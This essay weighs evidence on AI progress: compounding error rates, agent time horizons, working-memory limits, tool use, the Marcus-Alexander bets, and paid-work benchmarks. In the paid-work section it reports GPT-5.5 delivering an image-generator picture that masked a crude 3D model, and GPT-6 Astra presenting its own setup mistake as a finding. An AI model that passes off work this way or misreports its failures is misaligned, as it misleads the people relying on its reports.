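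A more serious difficulty is that the scoring is all or nothing, so a model that names 24 of 25 species correctly gets no credit. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each species right, no matter how many there are. An accuracy of 35% with four species implies a chance of 0.35^(1/4), or about 77%, for each one. The chance of a perfect answer would then be 0.77^10, or 7%, with ten species and about 0.1% with 25. The models did slightly better than that, so the scores would have fallen at least this steeply even if relating more species were no harder for the models. When Gemini erred, it often found part of the group and left out the rest, as this explanation predicts.

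Fesser and colleagues found that step-by-step instructions raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with four species but made no difference with 25. Taking the best of five attempts helped with four species but hardly at all with more, though this trial had only 15 questions for each number of species. The researchers conclude that the models cannot track many bindings in parallel. Their results are equally compatible with a steady rate of small mistakes, like the one Raju and Netrapalli proposed for long calculations. Scoring each species separately would help distinguish between these explanations.

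One chemistry task, which has a complexity of only 2, asks whether a set of molecules all have the same formula. GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time, about chance, and Gemini 76%. The near-perfect results at low complexity are therefore confined to algebra, where the items are easy to read. Longer numbers can reduce accuracy as much as more complex rules. On one kind of grid, GPT-5.2 dropped from 91% to 36% when each number had 20 digits instead of five, even though the relations were the same.

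Most REL problems use invented data, but one set uses real measurements of how mutations jointly affect a protein. GPT-5.2 chose the right description about 80% of the time with two mutations and 7 to 12% of the time with six. Guessing would have given 25%, so with six mutations something was leading it to favor wrong answers. This is some of the better evidence in REL for a real weakness, because multiple-choice scoring doesn't mark a long answer wrong for one slip.

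### Limits of the evidence from REL

The researchers tested whether longer output would help by raising the models' limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Scores on two kinds of algebra problem rose by only two or three percentage points, so a few thousand more tokens probably would not have helped much. But 16,384 tokens is a modest limit for reasoning models. Apple's team had allowed 64,000 for its puzzles a year earlier, and the effect of much longer reasoning on REL is unknown.

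The test of tools was even smaller. Fesser and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a chemistry toolkit for one task, in which the model sees some of the molecules with a given formula and has to list all the others. It found 9% of them, fewer than GPT-5.2 found without the toolkit. This result may not apply to tools in general, because the toolkit is mainly for reading and comparing molecules. The researchers produced the answer key with a different program, which lists every possible molecule. A model that can write and run its own code could solve the algebra grids by trying each rule in turn, much as GPT-4 handled the shuffled alphabets.

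GPT-5.4 is also the newest model in the study, and it took only two of the chemistry tasks. The models that took the main tests are about a year old, a long time by recent standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 93.8%. That rise does not guarantee a similar one on REL, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on one version of ARC and 7.8% on the next.

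The scores also don't show that models do worse than people, because the study reports no tests on people. John (2026), in *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*, an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work, says that AI systems struggle even with tasks that are "relatively simple for humans". The grids with one or two things to relate are certainly easy for people, but the models solved those too. Very few people could pick out the 25 sequences that belong together from a set of 50 genetic sequences, and in Halford's experiment with graphs, people did no better than chance once five factors interacted. ARC Prize had ordinary people play every game before it called the games easy. Testing people on REL in a similar way, with paper and unlimited time, would show how much of the decline at high complexity is specific to machines.

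## Why rising scores and simple failures can appear together

A single mistake can ruin an answer in REL's biology task, so a model with the same chance of getting each species right would score far worse on large groups than on small ones. The same effect appears in any task where one mistake is enough to fail, and it explains a good deal of the disagreement about progress.

### How small errors compound

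Suppose a task has n parts, and a model handles each part correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets the whole task right is p^n. The table compares three models on a short task and a long one. The last column gives the number of parts at which a model succeeds half the time. Solving p^n = 0.5 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Chance of getting one part right | Success with 5 parts | Success with 200 parts | Parts completed half the time |
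|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | about 0% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 13% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 82% | 693 |

Each model makes a tenth as many errors as the one above it. If a company released them two years apart, the error rate would fall at a steady pace, and the length of task the models complete half the time would grow about tenfold with each release, which is exponential growth. Over the same releases, scores on a benchmark of five-part tasks would rise sharply and then barely at all, because the benchmark had saturated, while scores on a benchmark of 200-part tasks would go from zero to poor and then suddenly to good.

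The best of these models would still make silly mistakes. A skeptic who gave it 200 different five-part tasks would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. A model that completes one-step tasks half the time must raise its accuracy per step from 50% to 71% to do the same on two-step tasks. Going from 512 steps to 1,024 only requires an improvement from 99.86% to 99.93%, which few short benchmarks could detect.

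Random slips can't explain every failure, however. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed all six attempts on a third of the tasks near its 50% time horizon. If it had an even chance of succeeding at each of these tasks on every attempt, it would fail all six on only one task in 64.

### Whether agents have a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a version of the p^n model to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Under this model, the chance of success declines exponentially with task length, and METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

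Under this constant-failure-rate model, an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Halving the failure rate doubles all of them, which would explain why METR finds similar growth at 50% and 80% success. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, a somewhat larger gap than the model predicts. The model fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

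In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the human time, s sets the overall scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. These estimates persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant half-life after all. On this reading, an agent that has survived the early part of a task is more likely to survive the next part.

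*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that METR's curves cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one. With equal numbers of both, it completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

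Repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations. In the example, the agent completes a one-hour task twice in a row 53% of the time, as often as it completes a two-hour task once. The two figures would differ if the failure rate changed during a task. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data, he found signs that it becomes more likely. That result depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and in the newer data it disappeared when Zhao included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The difficulty of a task might also grow faster than the time a person needs for it.

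### Long tasks with known steps

Experimenters can avoid the problem of mixed tasks by making the same task longer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models needed no plan or outside knowledge. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

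Accuracy on each individual turn also fell, so p was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones. Models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history had no mistakes, and they did worse the more mistakes it contained. A language model learns to continue a text in the same way it began, so it may keep making errors. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but they were no better at handling the mistakes in it. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

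Reasoning does not make errors fully independent, though. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, to do repetitive tasks without tools. In one, the model had to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of a small alphabet. Accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate allows in all 19 combinations of model and task. The formula that Hou and colleagues used is

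accuracy = e^(−bNa^(N−1))

where N is the length, b is the basic error rate, and a is how much the error rate grows with each added step. If b is 0.0001 and a is 1.03, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 83% at 100 and below 0.1% at 200. With a constant error rate (a = 1), it would still be 98% at 200.

Other steep curves fitted the data about as well, so the formula is only a convenient description. Each prompt also contained ten problems, and some of the decline may come from that extra workload. But the finding that errors are not independent is firm, so a score on long tasks can go from near zero to near perfect even more abruptly than the table suggests.

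### Holding many things at once

Each step in a running total needs only the last total and one new number. A relational problem requires the solver to keep track of several items at once, and each added item can make all the others harder to use.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, studied this with the N-back task from psychology. The model labels each letter in a series as matching or not matching the letter N places earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters r, t, k, r, the second "r" does not match, because the letter two places earlier is "t". The "r" three places back is a lure. Gong tested 15 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and all of them got worse as N grew. At N = 2, they typically labeled 79% of the lures one place away from the correct position as matches, but only 4% of other wrong letters.

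These models usually found the right letter. When they missed a match, their most important attention heads, which fetch information from earlier text, focused on the wrong place only 7 to 16% of the time. Sharpening the attention barely helped. But when Gong partly erased the identity of the other letters from the models' activations, performance improved in 42 of 43 cases. The 14-billion-parameter model then did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back. So the other letters were interfering with the models' use of the right one.

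*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models on processing a series of records, recognizing duplicates and keeping a running count. Without added text, the count stayed correct. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each step made the count wrong in every repetition, though the models still processed individual records almost as well.

A simple calculation shows what this does to p^n. Suppose the chance of mishandling an item is not fixed but proportional to the number of items in play, so that it equals cn. The chance of handling all of them correctly is then

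(1 − cn)^n ≈ e^(−cn²)

With c = 0.001, a model succeeds half the time with about 26 items. If training cuts c to a tenth of that, the number of items roughly triples, to about 83. With independent errors, the same improvement would raise it tenfold. Real interference may not follow this formula, but any effect of this kind makes progress look slower on tests that require handling many items at once than on long jobs made of separate steps. The REL results, in which accuracy fell as relational complexity rose, are consistent with this.

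Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs, each linking a name to a task, a model can recall before its performance drops halfway to chance. Among models of up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew as the 0.82 power of model size, so a model ten times larger could handle between six and seven times as many pairs. Performance declined gradually as pairs were added. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that a pass mark can make such a change look sudden, which is a reason for caution about reports that an ability has abruptly appeared or collapsed.

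Gong's models and those of Ravulapalli and Chadha are small by current standards and answered without written reasoning. A model that can write out a list has less to track internally. The experiments explain how load breaks independence but do not show how much load the best models of late 2026 can handle.

### Gains where a computer can check the answer

Error rates fall faster in some subjects than in others. Reinforcement learning requires a way to recognize success. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code millions of times with little computation, but it cannot easily check whether a business plan is wise.

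A small difference in error rate per step compounds over a long task. If training cuts the error rate per step to 0.1% in programming but only to 1% in office work, a model will complete 82% of 200-step programming jobs but only 13% of 200-step office jobs.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress and found that three had sped up: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in subjects where answers are harder to check.

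The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A program checks those answers too, so ease of checking cannot fully explain where progress accelerated. Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their training on such restricted conditions. If so, the gains may be narrower than "code and mathematics" and depend partly on the conditions a model works under. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

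Models also seem uneven across individual abilities. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot reliably tell the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. By July there was little evidence that they learned from earlier games.

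There is also evidence that the growth is not confined to one area. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas including self-driving, science questions and computer use. The data for any one area were noisy, but together they pointed to similar growth. Time horizons differ greatly between areas, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An area can therefore keep improving while lagging far behind others. If the horizons in two areas both double every seven months, but one is a hundred times shorter, that area will stay almost four years behind.

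In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asked how far training on checkable problems also improves other abilities. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet had such training, on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies received a reward when a program found their final answer correct. Others received scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

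| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answers checked | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the code score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also produced 45% of the gain from conversation training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues emphasize the remaining gap, which more checkable data did not close. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

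Gains spread beyond the subject of the training, but unequally. Most of the improvement in mathematics and code appeared after only 1,000 prompts, which suggests that the training largely drew out abilities the model already had. Such training may help less with abilities a model lacks. None of these tests isolates binding. In the experiments by He and colleagues, practice on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences of them.

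A program can easily generate stories about who gave what to whom and check the answers, so a lack of automatic checking is a poor explanation for failures of binding in text. If such failures persist, either companies have not trained on enough of these problems, or the training does not carry over to new combinations.

### Whether tools or models explain the gains

Marcus accepts that some recent systems are much better. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he attributed Claude Code's improvement to its neurosymbolic design rather than to scaling. He argued that whenever a model calls a program, symbolic AI, the older kind, is doing an important part of the work. He considers this a vindication of his career-long case for hybrid systems.

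Marcus's 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* bases that case on the idea that neural networks learn well but generalize poorly, while symbolic systems have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. For example, a line of code that copies x works for any x, including the odd numbers that his small neural networks got wrong in 1998.

Writing programs and using verifiers can help a lot because errors compound over long tasks. A model that wrote out all 32,767 moves of the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would need an error rate below one in 47,000 to succeed half the time. If it writes a program instead, it has to get only a few lines right. Now suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps, and a verifier catches every error and allows one fresh attempt. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, or once in 10,000 times, and success on a 200-step task rises from 13%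 to 98%. This benefit disappears if nothing can check the steps, which supports Marcus's expectation that these techniques work best in code and mathematics.

Defenders of the models reply that tools are useful only because models have learned through training when and how to use them. METR staff read transcripts of failed runs by an older version of GPT-4 and a later model. They found that the later model used tools much better and was much more likely to adapt after a mistake than to repeat the same action. Both models still had trouble when they had to seek out information or got no clear feedback.

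Some gains also appeared without outside tools. In the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably handle more than six numbers at once when it had to answer immediately. Its reasoning version, R1, handled more than 100, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. Marcus could reply that written reasoning is a use of symbols, as he said of GPT-6 Astra's notes. But that would make a neural network that writes out its reasoning a hybrid system, and very little evidence could then count against his view.

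Claude Code is a less convincing example than he suggests. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither of the companies' elaborate harnesses gave a longer time horizon than METR's default ones, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of METR's harnesses is a very simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Hundreds of thousands of lines of additional software therefore seem to have helped little on these tasks. Tools may still matter, because agents on METR's programming tasks can run code in a simple harness too.

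There is little reason to think that scaling has stopped helping. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, found little hard evidence that scaling will stop helping soon, although several prominent researchers consider it a dead end for human-level AI. Kaplan's remark that better algorithms drove most recent progress does not settle the dispute, because an algorithm can improve the network, its training or its use of tools. Epoch points out that companies began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate in the historical record.

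Forecasts of AI progress depend on how much of the gain came from the networks themselves and how much from the programs and verifiers used with them, even though this makes little difference to customers, who buy the whole system. If programs and verifiers produced most of the gains, progress should slow in areas that lack good ones, whereas it should spread further if the networks improved.

### An experiment that could separate them

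Researchers could test an old model and a new one, each with and without the newest tools, on the same unpublished tasks and with the same budget. The invented scores below show what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Old model, no tools | Old model, new tools | New model, no tools | New model, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools did most of the work | 20% | 70% | 30% | 80% |
| The model did most of the work | 20% | 30% | 70% | 80% |
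| The model learned to use the tools | 20% | 25% | 30% | 80% |

In the last case, one cannot meaningfully say what share of the gain comes from the tools, just as one cannot say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Zhang and colleagues' results come closest to this pattern, because their harness lowered one model's score and raised another's, and the second model's score rose further after training.

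Taking tools away would be an unfair test of a new model that had always practiced with them, because the situation would be unfamiliar. A better test would give two copies of the same network equal amounts of training, one with tools and one without, and then test each copy under both conditions. The tasks should include new combinations of steps that each copy can already do separately, and some should have no automatic checker. If the copy trained without tools matched the other on those combinations, the result would seriously weaken Marcus's explanation. If it fell far behind and caught up only when it could run programs, he would have much better evidence than the success of Claude Code.

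## How to weigh narrow gains against these tests

According to Premise 4, gains on other tests are not evidence of progress toward general intelligence if performance on compositional tests has not changed. That performance has changed, so the premise as stated no longer applies. But both sides still argue from particular successes and failures, and they disagree about how much each one shows.

### Success on published prompts

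Marcus stayed out of the 2022 bet on image prompts because he thought it was stupid. After Alexander won, Marcus wrote that generative systems can memorize anything and that a company can produce extra training data for any problem it knows about. Such a fix may work for that problem and fail on the next. He also raised the problem of contamination, since a public prompt may end up in a system's training data, perhaps along with variants written by a company's subcontractors.

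Marcus's other objection is logical. Alexander's victory post on Astral Codex Ten said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality", but the terms covered only five prompts. Marcus rightly called this the fallacy of composition, inferring that what is true of a part must be true of the whole. Winning the bet shows that GPT-4o could draw those five scenes, and any broader claim needs more evidence.

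Contamination is harder to judge because outsiders rarely know what a company trained its system on, but they can change a prompt's words and keep its structure. If the company fixed only the famous prompt, the system should fail on the variant. A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post tried this with ChatGPT. It correctly drew a purple sphere on a red block on a blue cube with a white cylinder nearby, and did very well with a horse riding a cowboy. It made many errors on the prompt about the woman and the watch that Marcus had used a few weeks earlier.

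So OpenAI had not just patched two famous prompts. It could still have trained on the whole family of prompts, since generating thousands of pictures of unlikely riders is easy. But a generator that learns from such pictures to put any rider on any mount has learned a general skill, though a small one. It would be more useful to know how far a prompt can differ from the training examples before the system fails, but a handful of variants can't show that.

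### Failures that someone went looking for

Critics' examples have the opposite bias. Suppose a generator gets 95% of ordinary prompts right. A critic who tries 100 of them will find about five failures, and readers who see only those five will think the system is hopeless. Marcus found his half a dozen counterexamples in under an hour but did not report how many prompts he had tried. He did report that all four attempts at his prompt for five characters on a stage failed, but that success rate covers only one prompt, which he had designed to be difficult.

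In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander argues that such lists keep getting shorter. In January 2020, Marcus published questions that GPT-2 had answered badly. For example, when asked how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another, GPT-2's answer was five. In 2022, Alexander gave nine of these questions to an advanced version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the grading is. It scored four and a half on six prompts that Marcus and a coauthor had later used against the original GPT-3. Alexander also tried a similar question each time to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

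This comparison probably overstates the improvement. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can fail a question once and pass it the next time. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, and a critic asks it 20 questions and publishes the ten it gets wrong. If someone asks the same model those ten again, it will get about five right without having improved. GPT-2 was surely worse than that on most of Marcus's questions, so some of the gain was real. To measure it, Alexander would have had to rerun the old model alongside the new one.

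He was also careful about the conclusion. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, does not keep track of a conversation, so it will answer "Hello" with "Hello" even an hour in. A programmer could fix this in an ELIZA 2.0 without anyone having to concede that ELIZA was intelligent. A critic can therefore be right about the missing ability even if every item on the list gets solved. But if a critic attributes a certain failure to a missing ability, and a bigger system of the same kind then succeeds, the critic has to admit that either the new system has the ability or the failure was never good evidence that the old one lacked it.

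### Ability and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a person knows or can do, from performance, what the person does in particular circumstances. A fluent speaker who is very tired makes grammatical mistakes but has not forgotten the grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that people who compare humans with machines had neglected this distinction, and that such comparisons are fair only if both work under similar constraints.

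Image classifiers, for instance, confidently label some pictures as an armadillo or another object when people see only static. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say that nothing is there. When Firestone and his colleague Zhenglong Zhou made people choose between labels too, the people picked the machine's label much more often than chance would predict, so the classifier's vision may be less alien than it seems.

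Marcus's watch may be a similar case. Image generators tend to draw watches showing 10:10. The reader who had tested the horse and the cowboy also asked ChatGPT for code that would draw a watch showing 3:20. The result was wrong, but the hands were not at 10:10, and ChatGPT's explanation showed that the code was meant to draw the right time. Claude's code was nearly perfect. These were one person's quick trials, but they suggest that the problem is at least partly in producing the picture rather than in understanding the request.

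Other readers brought up bicycles, which many people cannot draw from memory. One replied that bad proportions reflect poor technique, while leaving out a part or connecting it to the wrong one shows a lack of understanding. This distinction seems sensible. Still, anyone who takes ChatGPT's faulty tandem as evidence against it should first ask some people to draw one, since Marcus himself doubted that the average person could.

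A defender could use the distinction between competence and performance to explain away every failure. The remedy is to name the constraint blamed for a failure, remove it and see whether the failure disappears. Webb and colleagues did this when they let GPT-4 write programs to count through a shuffled alphabet. If nobody can identify such a constraint, repeated failure is good evidence that the ability is missing.

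### How much one result should change a belief

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a result if one hypothesis is true divided by its chance if the other is true. The two hypotheses here are that a generator's ability to combine objects is general and extends to new combinations, and that it is patchy and works mostly on combinations like those in training. The chances in this table are invented for illustration.

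| Result | Chance if general | Chance if patchy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves five well-known prompts | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Does not solve all five | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Solves most of 50 fresh prompts | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Does not solve most of the 50 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| A critic finds six failures after a long search | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the starting odds by a ratio gives the new odds. Someone who gives the general ability a 20% chance starts with odds of 1 to 4. Success on the five known prompts raises that chance only to about 23%, because a patchy generator would probably pass too. Success on the fresh prompts as well raises it to about 83%, provided the two results are independent under each hypothesis. The critic's six failures barely change the estimate in either direction.

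Failing the well-known prompts should change the estimate more than passing them. A failure would reduce the 20% to about 6%, because companies have had ample opportunity to train on those prompts. Imagen 4's failure to put a horse on an astronaut in June 2025 was therefore fairly strong evidence against it, while GPT-4o's success on the bet's prompts was weak evidence in its favor.

Passing a test on fresh prompts is strong evidence only if the tester decides in advance how many correct answers count as "most". If the pass mark is 40 out of 50, a generator that gets 85% of such prompts right will pass 88% of the time, while one that gets 70% right will pass only 8% of the time. If the tester sees a score of 36 and then lowers the mark to 35, the result loses most of its value as evidence, because the weaker generator would pass at that mark 57% of the time.

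The prompts also need to range from easy to hard, because both kinds of generator would pass a test with only easy prompts and fail one with only very hard prompts. Prompts with one relation, then two, then three are likely to include a level at which the two kinds of generator score differently. People should take the same test, because otherwise nobody knows what score to expect from a general ability. Conwell and Ullman's experiment lacked such a comparison.

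Marcus closed his reply to Alexander by suggesting another bet, with "more steel" in it. A bet on 50 unpublished prompts of this kind would suit them both. Alexander would need a generator that handles new combinations to win, and picking out a few bad pictures would not be enough for Marcus to win.

### Paid work

Tests of real work avoid some of these problems because nobody designed the tasks to make AI fail. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers and built a benchmark of 240 projects, such as animated advertisements, architectural plans and product designs. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's written brief and files, and it succeeds if human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

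The design meets most of the requirements for a good test. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private, each project has a human result for comparison, and every agent has to meet the same pass mark. They chose that mark after early trials showed that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. According to Scale AI's results page for the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people judge each project independently and the majority decides.

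| Date | Agent or model | Projects completed at professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

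The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In 13 months, the number of projects the best agent completed rose from about six to nearly 100.

Some of that rise comes from the software around the models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticized each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the first round. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the same kind of setup as Fable 5, and the better of the two, Opus 4.8, completed only about half as many projects as Fable 5, though on a smaller budget.

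If training had improved only programming and mathematics, such a large rise would be surprising, because most of the projects are design, audio, video and similar work. It would be less surprising if models do much of that work by writing code, for example to build a 3D object or animate a logo. Even then, a skill that companies trained in one area would be improving results in many others, and premise 4 gives no reason to ignore that.

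The index provides much less evidence about compositional reasoning itself. Scale AI classed 45.6% of the first agents' failures as poor-quality work, 35.7% as incomplete and 17.6% as having technical faults such as corrupt files. Some projects failed in more than one way. The smallest category, at 14.8%, was inconsistency, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. This is the category most like a failure to keep track of how parts fit into a whole.

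One project in the July test called for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. The AI judge's designers had tuned it on work from older models, which was easier to reject.

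The same report found that models' success on the index does not fall as projects take people longer. The models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. METR's time horizon depends on longer tasks being harder, so it can't summarize performance on this kind of work.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on the index to rise along with practical usefulness. But they warn that even a very high score would not mean AI could take over whole professions, because the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. For example, a freelance designer also has to find out what the client wants, but the index leaves out projects that required talking to the client.

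### One employer's own tasks

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the first round, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as failure because a manager would have sent back every piece of work. Hong ran a second round in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of capabilities. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

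The mistakes have little in common with errors on test questions about red cubes and blue cubes. GPT-6 Astra planned a pilot experiment and set the limit on answer length too low for the models in it, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, which had many examples of Epoch's clean style to follow, designed a graphic too cluttered to read. Most people would call the first mistake poor judgment, and experienced researchers make it too. A critic could still call it a relational mistake, because the system attributed an effect to the wrong cause.

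Hong and colleagues also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try and Epoch has partly automated it. This is reasonable if the goal is to find out what remains to be done. But when tasks that models can now usually do are removed, the average can stay low even as models take over more of the work.

### What a proof shows

A mathematical proof is a long structure whose validity depends on how its parts fit together. "For every number there is a larger one" is true, but "there is a number larger than every number" is false, although the two have almost the same parts. A proof that confuses such statements at any step is invalid. In a computer-checked proof, a program tests every step and rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't follow.

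Williams describes two recent results of this kind. In September 2026, an AI system produced a computer-checked proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven and perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Others have since verified that proof independently.

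Contamination cannot explain these results, because there was no proof to copy. The results are also very hard to reconcile with the idea that systems built on neural networks can only match fragments of what they have seen, unless matching fragments can produce new mathematics. In that case, it is a much more powerful method than critics supposed.

Narrow gains are weaker evidence about reliability, because a system with a checker can make many mistakes, discard the bad steps and try again. Companies also tend to announce their systems' successes and not their failures. One success refutes the claim that a system cannot do something, but it doesn't show how often the system can do it, or whether it could do as well where no program can check the steps. Marcus was addressing this last question in October when he said that OpenAI's mathematics might not generalize at all, and proofs alone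 cannot rule that out.

### Predictions with dates

A prediction made before the result is known avoids the problem of choosing examples afterward. In May 2026 Marcus wrote that he had a strong intuition Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, "and perhaps under 10%". Anthropic's *System Card* (April 7, 2026) describes the Mythos model of the time, Claude Mythos Preview, which has no entry on the index's leaderboard. The closest substitute is Fable 5, which Anthropic calls a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. It scored 15.8% in July.

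If Fable 5 is a fair substitute for Mythos Preview, Marcus's guess of under 20% was right and his guess of under 10% was wrong. Mythos Preview might well have scored lower than Fable 5, which is newer and had a generous budget. Marcus's prediction was a good one, made when many people were panicking about METR's graph. He used it to argue that AI could fully replace few human jobs, at least for now. It was much less useful as a guide to the next few months, because Fable 5.2 scored more than twice his upper figure six months later.

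Alexander's record is mixed as well. In June 2022 he expected OpenAI to release a much bigger but otherwise basically unchanged DALL-E 3 in a year or two, and he expected it to solve all the problems he had listed. DALL-E 3 came out within that time but got only two of the five prompts right. The problems did go away, but later than he had predicted.

Williams thinks that forecasters who expected rapid progress have generally done better than their critics. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025. A single miss proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 cases. But a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the following five years also held up surprisingly well.

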